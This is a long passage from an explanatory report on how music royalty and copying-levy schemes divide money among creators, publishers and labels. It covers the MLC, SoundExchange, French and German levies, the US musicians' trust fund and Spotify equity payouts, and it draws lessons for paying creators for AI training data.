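### Matching recordings to songs

A streaming service knows which recording it has played, but often doesn't know who wrote the song or what share each publisher owns. Until 2021, services had to license songs one by one, and when they couldn't find an owner they set the money aside. The Music Modernization Act of 2018 replaced that system with a blanket licence, which the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC) has run since January 2021.

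Each month the MLC's software compares the recordings that services report with a database of more than 52 million songs. Staff research some of the unmatched recordings by hand, and members can search the rest and propose matches. The MLC rechecks recordings that are still unmatched each month as new registrations arrive.

| Year of use | Royalties reported | Matched at first | Matched by March 2026 | Distributed by March 2026 |
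|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $674.9 million | 83.1% | 93.9% | 87.9% |
| 2022 | $738.7 million | 84.9% | 93.4% | 87.2% |
| 2023 | $1,072.3 million | 85.3% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| 2024 | $1,011.5 million | 84.3% | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| 2025 | $943.5 million | 84.5% | 88.6% | 80.9% |

The last column is lower because the MLC can match a recording to a song and have nobody to pay. If three people wrote a song and only one of their publishers has registered a share, the other shares stay unclaimed. Ownership disputes hold up a little more money. For 2021, about 12 per cent of the money had not reached an owner after roughly five years of searching, even though the music industry has a unique code for most recordings, a purpose-built database and a complete log of plays. A training data scheme would start without any of these for most text on the web.

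The search for owners is expensive, but the MLC deducts nothing from royalties to fund it. The streaming and download services pay a separate assessment, which came to $40.2 million in 2025, or 4.26 per cent of the royalties they reported. If the assessment counts as part of what the services pay in, administration takes about 4.1 per cent of the total. Without the assessment, the services might have agreed to higher royalties, though nobody can observe that. One clear advantage of the arrangement is that well-known publishers have no financial reason to object when the MLC spends money looking for obscure ones.

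The MLC also took over a backlog of royalties that services had failed to match between 2007 and 2020. The law limited services' liability for past infringement if they handed this money over. Music Ally's *MLC reveals $424.4m of unmatched US streaming royalties* put the total at $424,384,787 from 20 services. One more service brought it to about $427 million, and the final 2018–2020 rates later reduced it to $397.3 million. By June 2026 the MLC had distributed $236.6 million of this, just under 60 per cent.

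That is slow, although poor matching was only part of the reason. About 87 per cent of the backlog came from 2018 to 2020, when the rate was still in dispute, and the MLC could not start paying out that part until April 2024. According to its *Looking One Year Ahead*, the MLC had matched over $317 million of the backlog to registered songs but had paid out only $229 million at that point. About $88 million had therefore been matched but not yet paid to anyone.

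More than 95 per cent of the recordings that remain unmatched have each earned less than a dollar since 2021. They average between 5 and 6 cents, too little to justify searching for their owners. A few owners are due much more. In 2025 the MLC found over 220 unregistered owners and paid them nearly $4 million, an average of about $18,000 each.

### Money that nobody claims

The law requires the MLC to hold unmatched royalties in an interest-bearing account for at least three years, then distribute whatever is still unmatched to the owners it has identified, in proportion to their market shares. The MLC has not yet made any of these distributions. It plans to start in early 2027 with royalties for January 2021, of which less than $7 million remains, and then distribute one more month's unmatched royalties each month, leaving the older backlog until later.

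The MLC will divide the leftover royalties from unmatched songs separately for each service and type of subscription, in proportion to what each matched song has already earned there. If a service owed $50 million for a month and the MLC has paid out $43 million, a song that earned $1,000 will get about $163 more from the remaining $7 million. The people who wrote the unmatched songs get nothing, and they can no longer claim their royalties from the MLC once it has distributed them. The rule therefore moves money from people with poor paperwork to those whose songs were matched, and the more popular songs get more of it.

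Congress requires a publisher that receives leftover money to "pay or credit" at least half of it to its songwriters, whatever their contracts say. This is a stronger guarantee than songwriters have for ordinary mechanical royalties, where the contract alone sets their share. But the words "or credit" appear to let a publisher count the money toward an advance the songwriter has not yet earned back, instead of sending cash.

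Publishers hold ten of the 14 voting seats on the MLC's board, and songwriters hold the other four. The committee that drafts the policy for unclaimed money has five publishers and five songwriters, but the board must approve its proposals. This is an obvious conflict of interest, because the largest publishers would gain the most in dollars from an early distribution. So far the MLC has not distributed the money early. By 2027 it will have held the 2021 royalties for six years, twice the legal minimum. The Copyright Office recommended waiting at least five years after owners could first make claims online, according to the Songwriters Guild of America's *U.S. Copyright Office Hands Music Creators a Victory*.

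### A split written into law

Before 1995, American law gave singers and record labels no royalty when somebody played their recordings in public. Ordinary radio stations still pay only for songs, not for recordings. In 1995 Congress created a right that covers digital transmissions and added a statutory licence for services that don't let listeners choose the track. These services are mainly internet radio and the satellite broadcaster SiriusXM.

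The law divides what these services pay, after SoundExchange has taken its costs:

- 50 per cent goes to the owner of the recording, usually a label.
- 45 per cent goes to the featured artist or artists.
- 2.5 per cent goes into a fund for session musicians.
- 2.5 per cent goes into a fund for session singers.

Artists get their 45 per cent even if they own no part of the copyright. SoundExchange pays them directly, so the label can't keep the money to recover an advance. When Congress wrote direct payment into the statute in 2002, it recorded that the parties had already negotiated this arrangement.

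SoundExchange (2026) gives every play of a recording on a given service the same value, with no bonus for hits. It also credits artists who have never joined, though they must register before it can pay them. ASCAP and PRS, by contrast, cannot pay a songwriter who belongs to no society.

In 2025 SoundExchange collected $1.052 billion and distributed $992 million. It reports an operating administrative rate of 6.3 per cent, up from 4.3 per cent in 2023. Its total expenses were $88 million, or 8.4 per cent of collections, so the reported rate evidently leaves out or offsets some of its spending. Distributions fell from $1.054 billion in 2024. SoundExchange attributes the fall to fewer legal settlements, lower revenue reported by SiriusXM and alleged underpayments by that company, which it sued in 2023. A pool that depends heavily on one customer can shrink quickly, which reduces payments to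 performers.

About $903 million of the 2025 total came through the statutory licence. If SoundExchange deducts 6.3 per cent, the featured artists' share is at most about $380 million. The actual share is lower because labels receive all of a related royalty for the copies that services keep on their servers. Individual payments vary widely, and the accounts don't break them down. SoundExchange (2025) says it has paid more than $12 billion to over 700,000 music creators since 2003. That averages about $17,000 each over about 22 years, but the $12 billion includes payments to labels and other owners.

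Someone still has to decide who counts as a featured artist. By default, SoundExchange divides a band's share equally among its members. If they disagree, it holds all of the band's money until they settle the dispute elsewhere. One such dispute, over the Puerto Rican salsa band El Gran Combo, reached a federal appeals court in *Ithier v. Aponte Cruz*. The court found that the band's lead vocalist was entitled to royalties, according to Mondaq's *First Circuit Finds That El Gran Combo's Lead Vocalist Is Entitled*.

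The 1995 split also left out producers and sound engineers. Many artists voluntarily share royalties with them by sending SoundExchange a letter of direction. In 2018 Congress allowed producers, mixers and engineers of older recordings to claim 2 per cent of the receipts if they have a contract for a share and the artist neither answers their requests nor objects. That 2 per cent comes out of the artist's 45 per cent, and the label still receives half.

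After three years, SoundExchange may use unclaimed royalties to cover its own costs. That reduces the deduction from everyone else's payments, which most helps the labels and artists who already earn the most. The MLC handles unclaimed money differently, but the result is similar. American states normally take custody of abandoned money and hold it for its owner, but section 114 overrides those state laws.

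### What $100 pays under each rule

Suppose a digital radio service owes $100 for playing one singer's recordings. In the first of three cases, the service uses the statutory licence, and SoundExchange deducts its 6.3 per cent. In the other two, the label licenses the service directly, and its recording contract gives the singer 20 per cent. The 20 per cent is illustrative, since contracts vary widely.

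| Who gets the cash | Section 114 | Direct licence, advance unpaid | Direct licence, advance repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoundExchange | $6.30 | $0 | $0 |
| Label | $46.85 | $100 | $80 |
| Featured singer | $42.16 | $0 | $20 |
| Session performers | $4.69 | $0 | $0 |

The singer who still owes her label money gets $42.16 under the statutory licence and no cash under the direct licence. With the direct licence, the label takes $20 off her debt, but she sees cash from that only if she eventually pays off the whole balance. Even with a 50 per cent royalty rate, her debt would fall by $50 and she would still receive no money in the meantime. A singer with no debt and a 50 per cent contract would do better with the direct licence, because she would get $50 instead of $42.16. Direct payment is most helpful to artists with low royalty rates or large debts to their labels.

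The label has a strong reason to avoid the statutory licence. If the singer is in debt to it, the label could offer the service the same recordings for $50, half the statutory price, and still take in more cash than the $46.85 it gets from SoundExchange. The service would save $50, and both would gain at the expense of the singer and the session performers.

Section 114 applies the split only to transmissions under the statutory licence, so a direct licence avoids it. For any other licensed transmission, performers are entitled to whatever their contracts provide, according to the passage quoted in *Ithier v. Aponte Cruz*. SiriusXM signed direct licences with some independent labels in the early 2010s. Much more money falls outside the split because the statutory licence doesn't cover plays on services such as Spotify, where listeners choose the track. Labels negotiate the price of those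 plays, and artists' contracts determine how much the artists receive.

It is unclear how much digital radio money bypasses the statutory split. SoundExchange's accounts for 2025 include about $149 million from outside the statutory licence, but that figure combines private licences with settlements and foreign royalties, and the accounts don't show how performers were paid. They also leave out direct deals that never go through SoundExchange. Most of the money SoundExchange handles still comes from the statutory licence, probably in part because that one licence covers every recording on the market. A label that openly cut its artists out would also have trouble signing new ones. An AI developer that wants only a few large catalogues would care less about getting every recording under one licence. To prevent a bypass, a law on training payments would have to apply its split to private deals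 as well.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

Under section 115, the MLC pays the song's owner. A songwriter who publishes her own work receives the full royalty. If she has a publisher, the publisher receives the royalty and passes on her contractual share once she has paid off any advance. The MLC deducts nothing from royalties, while SoundExchange deducts about 6 per cent, but for a creator in debt to her publisher or label, who receives her share matters much more than that difference.

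But when somebody streams a song, ASCAP or BMI also pays the songwriter her half of the performance royalty directly. The Board's total for songs includes the performance royalty, and the mechanical royalty is roughly what remains after subtracting it. A songwriter's streaming income is therefore less exposed to recoupment than it appears from section 115 alone.

Section 114 created a new source of income, so reserving half of it for performers took nothing from what labels already earned. By contrast, when streaming arrived, publishers had been collecting mechanical royalties for nearly a century under contracts that already divided the money. AI training is closer to the Section 114 case, since most authors and publishers have never earned anything from it. Reserving a share for authors will become harder as publishers sign more deals and come to rely on the income.

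Labels may have taken back some of the performers' gain. A label that expects to lose half of the digital radio money can offer smaller advances or lower royalties on everything else. The $42 that the singer in the example receives from SoundExchange may therefore be more than the rule has added to her income. Measuring the rule's effect on her income would require recording contracts from before and after the change, which labels keep private.

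Both licences also depend on a log of every play, which AI training doesn't produce. A scheme without such a log could still copy the split between classes, because a law can reserve 45 per cent of a fund for authors without anyone knowing which books influenced a model. It would need another way to divide the money within each class. Section 114 already does this on a small scale for session performers. Their 5 per cent goes into two funds with independent administrators, who pay musicians and singers whether or not they belong to a union.

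## European copying levies and an American musicians' fund

For decades, European levies have compensated rights holders for private copying that nobody logs. Makers and importers of copying equipment pay the levies, and in return people may copy music, films and texts for their own use without asking the owner. Germany began charging a levy on tape recorders in 1965. Most of the money now comes from phones, computers and tablets. Since 2001, EU law has required "fair compensation" wherever a member state allows private copying. In the French government report *Rapport du Gouvernement au Parlement sur la rémunération pour copie privée*, Alaoui, Maréchal and colleagues (2022) counted 23 member states with a working system, of which only Finland funded it from the state budget.

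### How France arrives at a price

A commission sets the French tariffs. Rights holders have 12 of its 24 seats, makers and importers have six, and consumer groups have six. A polling company asks a sample of people what they have copied onto their devices. The commission removes copies from illegal sources and values each of the rest at 15 per cent of what rights holders would earn from a lawful equivalent, such as a DVD. It then applies this formula:

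**levy = (value per copy × number of copies ÷ average storage capacity − negotiated reduction) × usage adjustment**

The usage adjustment allows for the fact that people with twice the storage don't make twice as many copies. For phones with more than 32 gigabytes, it was based on the answers of five people.

The negotiated reduction affects the levy more than the measurements do. It averages 55 per cent, and for a standard external hard drive it cut the levy from €52 to €6. Attendance at meetings therefore matters too. Between 2010 and 2021 the rights holders' representatives missed 2 per cent of meetings, the makers' 20 per cent and the consumers' 47 per cent. Most of the makers walked out in 2012, and the commission did no work until 2015. Makers and rights holders still disagree about what a copy is worth. According to minutes published by the Ministère de la Culture (2026), makers want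 the calculation to include streaming revenue, while rights holders use the price of a permanent copy.

In Germany, collecting societies negotiate levies with device makers' associations. If the talks fail, the societies set a tariff, which the makers can challenge in court. ZPÜ collects for nine societies. Its *Transparenzbericht 2025* reports levy income of €199.1 million in 2025, up from €182.1 million. Phones brought in 39 per cent of that income, and costs were 4.1 per cent. ZPÜ doesn't handle levies on photocopiers, printers and scanners, which earned another €45.5 million for VG WORT, the German society for writers and publishers.

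France collects around €250 million a year in copying levies, down from a peak of nearly €300 million about a decade ago, according to the Ministère de la Culture (2025). In 2022 its levy on a new phone with more than 64 gigabytes of storage was €14, while Germany charged €6.25 for any new phone.

### Whether buyers or makers bear the cost

In principle, the people who copy should bear the cost of the levy. Device makers pay it and are expected to raise their prices to recover it. The best evidence on whether they do comes from Spain, which collected no levy on devices for three years. Alaoui and colleagues report that prices did not fall. Either makers and retailers had been absorbing the levy, or they kept the saving when it ended.

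One country's experience can't settle the question. A €14 levy is about 3 per cent of the average price of a new phone in France, so ordinary price movements could easily hide its effect. Large makers may also set similar prices across several countries. The French inspectors lacked detailed enough price data to test this, and makers treat their pricing as confidential.

Sellers may absorb a levy of a few per cent in their margins without much effect on the market, but a larger one gives buyers a reason to shop elsewhere. French levies on USB sticks once ranged from 20 to 45 per cent of the average selling price, and makers blamed them for weak sales of high-capacity sticks. A market research firm estimated that 29 per cent of the French market for external hard drives in 2015 consisted of sales outside the official channels. The commission later cut both levies sharply.

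### The French split and the cultural quarter

Copie France, the society that collects the levy, first divides the money among music, video, text and images according to the copying surveys. The law then sets the shares within each kind of work.

| Kind of work | Authors | Performers | Producers or publishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Film and television | one third | one third | one third |
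| Text and images | 50% | none | 50% |

Parliament set these shares in 1985 to guarantee newcomers, especially performers, a substantial part of the new income. Performers receive as much from the levy as record producers do. Under a 2022 industry agreement on streaming, labels ordinarily guarantee performers only 11 or 13 per cent of what the labels receive from a platform. Music publishers can still share in the authors' half of the levy, because that money goes through SACEM, a society of songwriters and publishers.

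Each society must also spend a quarter of its levy money on cultural projects: new works, live performance, training for artists and arts education. For example, the CFC, which distributes levy money to press publishers, received €2.82 million from Copie France in 2024, according to its *Répartition de vos droits* (2025). It set aside €705,551 for culture, took €63,500 for its own costs and made a small adjustment to its reserve, which left publishers with €2.04 million, or 72 per cent.

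Across all the societies, the cultural quarter comes to about €75 million a year and helps fund more than 10,000 grants. Three music societies gave festivals €12.3 million in 2019, close to the €13.7 million that the main state bodies gave in 2017. The cultural quarter need not go to the people whose work the public copied, so a songwriter with a much-copied hit may get nothing from it while a little-known band is paid to play at a festival.

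The EU Court accepted this kind of spending in 2013 as an indirect payment to rights holders, as long as it is transparent and does not discriminate. A German academic author has since challenged VG WORT's use of copying levies to support scholarly publishing, and the case has reached the EU Court. In *The role of CMOs beyond revenue collection* (2026), the Society of Audiovisual Authors welcomed Advocate General Szpunar's February 2026 opinion as recognition that collecting societies help to build a country's culture. A contributor to the copyright blog IPKat sees no legal basis for deductions that may benefit people who hold no copyright. VG WORT has stopped awarding new printing grants while the case continues.

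### What individual French creators received

Half of the nearly 200,000 authors and performers who received money from the French levy in 2020 got less than €80, while the average was €600. Alaoui and colleagues found this by asking the collecting societies for anonymised lists of payments. The accounts of ASCAP and PRS don't show what a typical member earns.

In total, these people probably received between 26 and 41 per cent of the €295.6 million that Copie France collected that year. The higher estimate, about €120 million, is based on the average of €600 each. The lower estimate, about €76 million, is based on the payee numbers and averages that the same report gives for eight societies. Most of the rest went to producers, publishers, cultural projects and running costs, or the societies had not yet paid it out.

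The societies' own rules make a great difference to who gets it.

| Society | Median payment | Average payment | Average for the top 1% | Share going to the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SACEM (songwriters) | €20 | €480 | €26,107 | about 54% |
| SOFIA (book authors) | €128 | €262 | €2,769 | about 11% |

Most French societies divide levy money in proportion to the other royalties a member earns, so the best-paid members receive most of it. Some societies for text and images divide part of the money equally among their members. Success in music may also be more concentrated than in books, so the rules probably don't explain the whole gap. But the rules do show that a scheme can avoid both paying everyone the same trivial sum and giving half the money to stars, even without a record of each use.

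The levy also matters more to people who earn little. For three-quarters of recipients, it made up at least 40 per cent of the total their collecting society paid them, and most of those totals were small.

### When publishers lost their half

Germany and Belgium once gave publishers about half of the money from copying levies on texts. Two court rulings took that share away, and legislators later restored part of it. The devices subject to levies and the tariffs stayed much the same throughout, so these changes are probably the closest thing in copyright law to an experiment on how the money is split.

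The first ruling concerned Belgium, where the law gave publishers half of the compensation for photocopying and did not require them to pass any of it on to authors. In November 2015, the EU Court held in *Hewlett-Packard Belgium v Reprobel* that this broke EU law. The compensation makes up for harm to holders of the reproduction right, and the 2001 directive does not list publishers among them.

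In Germany, VG WORT's own distribution rules split levy money equally between publishers and authors, according to the weekly Jungle World. On 21 April 2016 the Federal Court of Justice ruled, in a suit by the author Martin Vogel, that the statutory payments belonged to authors alone. The Bundestag's research service doubted in a 2016 paper that the Belgian ruling had to apply in Germany. Belgian publishers got their share under a statute and German publishers under a private agreement, and the service argued that authors might be free to give up part of their payments even if a legislature could not take it from them.

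VG WORT then demanded about €100 million back from publishers for 2012 to 2015 (Bundesregierung, *Verlegerbeteiligung in der Verwertungsgesellschaft WORT*, 2017), or about €25 million a year. Claims for earlier years had expired. The demand covered only payments required by law, such as the copying levies, and not what publishers had earned from rights that VG WORT licensed (VG WORT, 2016).

Authors could waive their back payments in favour of their publisher, and VG WORT would then reduce its claim against the publisher by the same amount. The society kept the waivers anonymous, presumably because authors who hoped to sell another book would have found it hard to refuse their publisher openly. Authors who waived nothing were to be paid in full even if their publisher failed to repay, and VG WORT would cover any shortfall from its reserves. In April 2017 the government still had no final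 figures for repayments or waivers, so the €100 million is only the amount VG WORT claimed.

Parliament wanted to keep authors and publishers in the same society. The justice ministry (BMJV) paper *Regelungsvorschläge zur Sicherung der gemeinsamen Rechtewahrnehmung von Urhebern und Verlegern* quotes Parliament's reasoning that publishers play a substantial part in creating the works. A law that took effect on 24 December 2016 let an author grant her publisher a share, but only after publication or when she registered the work with VG WORT. This timing protected her because a publisher has much more leverage before she signs her contract than after the book is out. According to the arts magazine Tiefgang, for the 2017 payouts authors received a first instalment before publishers got anything, and VG WORT changed some of its quotas in authors' favour.

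The EU's 2019 copyright directive allowed member states to give publishers a share again. Germany did so in June 2021. Authors there receive at least two-thirds unless the collecting society sets a different division.

| Period | Rule for German levy money | Author's part of €100 | Publisher's part of €100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until April 2016 | VG WORT's distribution rules | €50 | €50 |
| After the 2016 ruling | Authors only, unless the author agrees to share | €100 without consent | €0 without consent |
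| Since June 2021 | Statutory share for publishers | €67 at the standard minimum | €33 |

Authors therefore received a third more of each €100 than before the rulings. VG WORT's 2025 payouts roughly fit the new rule, with large differences between kinds of writing. The shares here come from the totals in VG WORT's *Geschäftsbericht 2025*, and some categories include library lending fees as well as levies.

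| Kind of writing | Paid to authors | Paid to publishers | Authors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts on the web | €39.3 million | €9.9 million | 80% |
| Scholarly books | €17.5 million | €9.4 million | 65% |
| Scholarly articles | €6.5 million | €5.8 million | 53% |
| Fiction and public library lending | €7.9 million | €3.8 million | 67% |
| Printed press | €7.5 million | €1.4 million | 84% |

A rule change moved tens of millions of euros from one group to the other, although the data about copying had not improved. As with American digital radio, the accounts can't show whether the group that lost money recovered it through less generous contracts.

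VG WORT's payments for web texts are the closest precedent for paying for the writing that AI developers collect online. VG WORT can't see who copies an article, so it counts visits instead. Authors and publishers had tagged 38.9 million texts by 2025, and it counted 37.4 billion visits to them that year. It paid 47,713 authors an average of about €820, while authors who never registered received nothing.

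VG WORT also spends some money according to need. In 2025 it put €2.87 million into a fund that mainly subsidises freelance authors' pensions, and €0.7 million into one for authors and publishers in hardship. Few of the people who depend on these decisions can vote on them, because only members can vote and the society has 1,429 members, compared with about 368,000 registered authors and publishers in Germany.

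### The union that taxed its own records

In the 1930s and 1940s, records, jukeboxes and radio were replacing live musicians in hotels, theatres and bars. The American Federation of Musicians had well over 100,000 members, most of whom never made a record. Its president, James Petrillo, thought the few who did were helping put the rest out of work. On 1 August 1942 he ordered all members to stop recording.

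Decca gave in after a little over a year. RCA Victor and Columbia held out until November 1944. They agreed to pay the union a royalty on every record sold, from a quarter of a cent on the cheapest to five cents on expensive ones. None of it went to the musicians on the records, who had already received their session wages. The union used the money to hire members across the country to play free concerts in places such as parks, schools and hospitals.

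Congress did not want a union to control such a fund, and the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 banned most payments from employers to unions. Petrillo called a second recording strike for 1948. It ended that December with a compromise that kept the royalty but gave the money to an independent trustee, who ran what became the Music Performance Trust Fund.

The fund gave paid work to musicians who could not earn anything from records, and it gave the public free music. It also suited Petrillo, because far more members benefited from the fund than made records. But a few concert fees a year could not replace a steady job in a hotel band, and the fund did nothing to slow the spread of recorded music.

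Studio musicians in Los Angeles came to resent the trust fund because their playing earned the royalty but most of it went to people elsewhere, many of whom made their living outside music. In the mid-1950s the union also began redirecting to the fund payments that the players regarded as their own pay, including fees for old films that the studios had sold to television. The trumpeter Cecil Read led a revolt in the Los Angeles branch in 1956, and the players sued. In 1958 they founded a rival union, the Musicians Guild of America, which won the right to represent musicians at the major film studios. Petrillo stepped down as the older union's president that year.

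The federation won the studio players back in 1961. In 1964 it and the labels agreed to divert part of the royalty into a second fund, which pays recording musicians in proportion to their session wages. Both funds still exist. The settlement resembles the French levy in that some of the money is paid for specific work and some supports the profession as a whole.

### Paying the people copied or the people displaced

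Petrillo's fund was meant to help people who lose income to a new technology. Licensing pays the owners of the works that a company uses, who may be different people. An illustrator, for example, can lose commissions to an image generator that never trained on her pictures. A collective fund can pay her even though she would receive no individual payment for training data. The Los Angeles revolt shows that people whose work brings in the money will support a fund for their colleagues only up to a point. France has probably been able to keep reserving a quarter of its copying levy for collective purposes because the other three-quarters goes to individual rights holders.

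Public law governs the levies, so the French inspectors and the German courts could examine how societies divided the money. A fund set up by private contract between developers and a few large rights holders would not have to disclose its accounts in the same way.

Levies would be harder to apply to AI than to phones because a foreign company can sell an AI service without shipping anything into the country. Copie France already struggles to collect from sellers on online marketplaces, even though their phones have to be physically imported. Levy income also depends on sales of the products named in the law. VG Bild-Kunst's *Geschäftsbericht 2025* reports that the German visual artists' society's income fell by €7.3 million in a year, mainly because it received less from domestic sources such as device levies.

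Most levy money stays in the country that collects it, which makes some sense when people mainly copy local music and television. In 2025 VG WORT distributed €39.2 million for scholarly writing and sent lump sums of €0.9 million to foreign societies in that field, mainly in the United States and Britain. Adami (2026), a French performers' society, received €2.3 million in copying levies from abroad. Training data comes from all over the world, but a national levy on AI services that followed this pattern would mostly pay the country's own creators.

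The musicians who went on strike in 1942 also had leverage that most creators now lack, because labels could not make new records with union players until they agreed to pay. AI developers already have copies of most of the works they want, so a strike by authors or illustrators would deprive them only of new material. European levies never depended on such leverage, because legislators imposed them.

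## How record labels shared streaming money with artists

Unlike American internet radio, Spotify and similar services pay for recordings under private contracts with record labels. The labels' contracts with artists then set the artists' share. Most of what outsiders know about the split comes from one leaked licence, the labels' sales of their Spotify stock, and a British regulator that could make labels hand over their contracts.

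### What labels received besides royalties

A streaming service normally pays a label a percentage of its revenue, in proportion to the label's share of plays. Large labels often also negotiate an advance against those royalties, or a minimum guarantee, under which the service tops up royalties that fall below a fixed sum. If royalties come to less than the advance or the guarantee, the label keeps the difference, which the industry calls breakage. No particular recording earned this money, so an ordinary royalty clause may give artists no claim to it.

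In May 2015 the technology site The Verge published Sony Music's 2011 licence to Spotify. Spotify had agreed to pay Sony $42.5 million in advances over three years. It also gave Sony $9 million in advertising, according to *Sony*, a Hypebot article on the reaction to the leak.

If Sony's recordings had earned $40 million in royalties over those three years, the breakage would have been $2.5 million; at $60 million, there would have been none. *Verge leak shows how Sony let Spotify get off cheap* (2015), a post on the musicians' blog The Trichordist, said the advances had probably been too small to leave any breakage. It called them low for a company with Sony's market share, and added that an advance does not excuse a label from paying artists for their streams.

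Advertising is harder to share with artists than cash. In a lawsuit over American Idol recordings, the plaintiffs alleged that Sony had accepted advertisements on Spotify instead of charging market rates for the music. Fortune (2015) stressed that these allegations were unproven, and questioned why Sony would cheat its artists to help a company it owned only about 5 per cent of. But a label could benefit simply by keeping more of the money for itself. If it pays artists 20 per cent of royalties, it keeps $8 million of a $10 million payment, so it would do better to take $9 million in equity or advertising that it did not have to split with them.

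In response to the leak, Sony said it voluntarily credited artists with a share of all breakage, meaning unallocated income from advances, guarantees and flat payments. It did not explain how it divided the money. If an artist still owes Sony an advance, the credit reduces that debt instead of being paid out in cash.

Breakage, the streaming income that no specific recording has earned, now seems to be a small part of the total. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, in its *Music and streaming final report* (2022), put it at between 0.5 and 5 per cent of record companies' streaming revenue in 2021. Labels typically divide it among artists by a rule such as each artist's share of streams. The proportion may well have been higher when services were new and had few listeners. The whole of a flat fee for AI training would resemble breakage.

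Some major labels also have most-favoured-nation clauses on price. If a streaming service offers another label a higher rate, it must offer the major that rate too. A service that wanted to pay a small label a little more might therefore have to raise its payments to a company with a quarter of all streams. The CMA saw no sign that Universal used such clauses in Britain, but found them in some of the other majors' contracts.

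In 2021 the major labels earned 42 per cent more per stream than other record companies, up from 31 per cent in 2017. A likely reason is that a large streaming service needs every major's catalogue but could manage without most small labels. Clauses that stop a small label from getting better terms than a major are a less likely explanation, because they still allow equal terms.

Artists usually cannot see these terms, because nearly all licences include confidentiality clauses. An artist can audit her label, but the label may show her auditor only a sample of the data it received from the services. The leak gave exact terms for one label and one service, when Spotify was still small. The CMA's figures are far more representative because they draw on contracts and accounts from all three majors, though the CMA had to publish many of the figures as ranges or averages.

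### Who shared the Spotify windfall

The major labels acquired shares in Spotify around its launch in 2008, as they licensed their catalogues to it. Merlin, an agency that negotiates licences for independent labels, also acquired shares. Artists could reasonably argue that the shares were partly payment for their recordings, but ordinary royalty contracts included little about shares.

Most independent labels had already pledged to share any profit from the shares with their artists, according to Complete Music Update, when Warner announced a similar policy in February 2016. Sony also made a commitment that year. Both companies acted after the leak and the American Idol suit, though the timing does not prove that either event prompted them. Neither promise settled whether artists with unrecouped balances, meaning advances and costs they had not yet earned back, would receive cash.

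Spotify listed on the New York Stock Exchange in April 2018. The table combines the CMA's figures with those in three Music Business Worldwide articles: *Universal has sold a chunk of Spotify stock for around $467M* (2026), *Warner sells entire stake in Spotify* (2018) and *Merlin cashes in its entire equity stake in Spotify*.

| Holder | Stake at listing | Sold | Artists' part | Unrecouped balances |
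|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony | 5.7% | About half in 2018, for $768 million | About $250 million, including distributed labels | Ignored |
| Warner | About 2% | All in 2018, for $504 million | $126 million, including some distributed labels | Deducted |
| Universal | About 3.5% | $467 million in the first half of 2026 | About $131 million (estimate) | To be ignored |
| Merlin | About 0.5% | All in 2018, for over $100 million (estimate) | Depended on each member label | Depended on each member label |

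The two 2018 payouts show how much recoupment can matter. A singer who owed Warner a lot of money only had that debt reduced, while a Sony singer in the same position got cash. In Music Week's *Warner Music Group letter reveals Spotify windfall terms for artists* (2018), Warner said it had used its usual method for royalties and breakage. Warner never said how much of the $126 million it paid out in cash, so artists could have received much less than that.

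Sony's formula is public because managers and labels passed its letters to the press. Music Business Worldwide's *Revealed how Sony's $750m Spotify equity cash will be shared with artists* gives the example of an artist who brought in 0.33 per cent of Sony's Spotify revenue and 0.5 per cent of its revenue from all formats between 2008 and 2018. Sony averaged the two percentages, which helped artists who had sold CDs and downloads before Spotify grew large. The artist's average share of the $750 million was about $3.11 million. Sony then applied the royalty rate in the artist's contract. At a rate of 16 per cent, the artist received $498,000 and Sony kept the rest.

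Warner also applied contractual rates. Public pressure therefore got Sony's artists paid in cash but did not change the percentage each contract gave them. Sony counted nearly 100,000 artists in its calculation, so dividing the $250 million equally would have given each about $2,500, even with the distributed labels' share included.

Whether and how much independent labels were paid depended on their distributor. Sony paid all eligible labels and took no distribution fee, though labels that had moved to a competitor before the listing apparently got nothing. Warner paid distributed labels only where their contracts required it. Merlin, a non-profit, shared its proceeds among more than 800 members in proportion to their Spotify turnover, according to Kudos Distribution, a member. The labels then had to honour their own pledges to artists.

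When Taylor Swift signed with Universal in November 2018, she required the company to share the proceeds of any sale of its Spotify stock with its artists on a non-recoupable basis. She wrote that Universal had agreed to what it believed would be "much better terms" than other major labels had paid. Few artists could have won this condition, and most of those who benefit had no part in negotiating it.

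Universal kept its shares for more than seven years. Universal's stake would have been worth roughly $900 million at the price Sony got in 2018. By the end of 2025, its remaining 3.1 per cent was worth €3.2 billion. In April 2026, Universal said it would sell half and use its own part of the proceeds for share buybacks.

Universal has not published the artists' percentage. Music Business Worldwide estimates it at 28 per cent, using figures from a takeover proposal by the investor Bill Ackman. If the estimate is right, Universal's artists will get a slightly larger percentage than Warner credited to its artists, but less than the roughly one third that Sony paid out. Sony's figure includes distributed labels, so it is not quite comparable. Universal still had about $1 billion of shares to sell in August 2026. Including those, the artists' part could come to around $410 million.

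### What streaming pays British artists

The share sales were one-off windfalls. The best evidence on regular income is British and started with a parliamentary inquiry. Hesmondhalgh, Osborne and colleagues surveyed and interviewed musicians for *Music creators' earnings in the digital era* (2021), a report for the government's Intellectual Property Office. They also analysed Official Charts Company data for one month, roughly October, in each year from 2014 to 2020.

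The number of artists with any British streams almost doubled over that period, from about 218,000 to 424,000. The top 1 per cent of artists consistently took 78 to 80 per cent of the streams, and the top 10 per cent took 98 per cent. In the 2020 sample, 77 per cent of artists had fewer than 1,000 streams in the month. Musicians who answered the survey earned an average of 6 per cent of their music income from streaming. Before the pandemic, concerts were performers' largest source of income.

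The researchers estimated that an artist needs around a million British streams a month over a long period to have a chance of earning a living from music. Only about 1,700 artists in the 2020 sample reached that level. The CMA calculated that 12 million British streams a year earn an artist on a major label about £12,000. The majors' British artists get more than half of their streaming income from abroad, so the worldwide total would typically be more than twice as much.

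The CMA's totals also show how unequal earnings are among artists who have, or once had, a major-label contract. These 21,882 British artists earned £47.2 million from British streams in 2021, before recoupment. The most successful 387 earned £38.6 million, or nearly £100,000 each. The other 21,500 or so earned £8.6 million, about £400 each.

Streaming services increased their share of British streaming revenue from 26 per cent in 2017 to 32 per cent in 2021, mainly at the expense of record companies, whose share after paying artists' royalties fell from 40 to 37 per cent. The shares of artists and songwriters hardly changed.

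The CMA decided not to open a full market investigation. It concluded that artists earn little mostly because so many of them compete for listeners who favour a few stars, and that more competition between labels would do little to change this. It thought a change in copyright law, such as a guaranteed royalty for performers, might do more for them, but warned that labels could respond by paying smaller advances. When it published the report, the CMA (2022) said it was for politicians to decide whether the existing division is fair.

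### What the labels risk and what they earn

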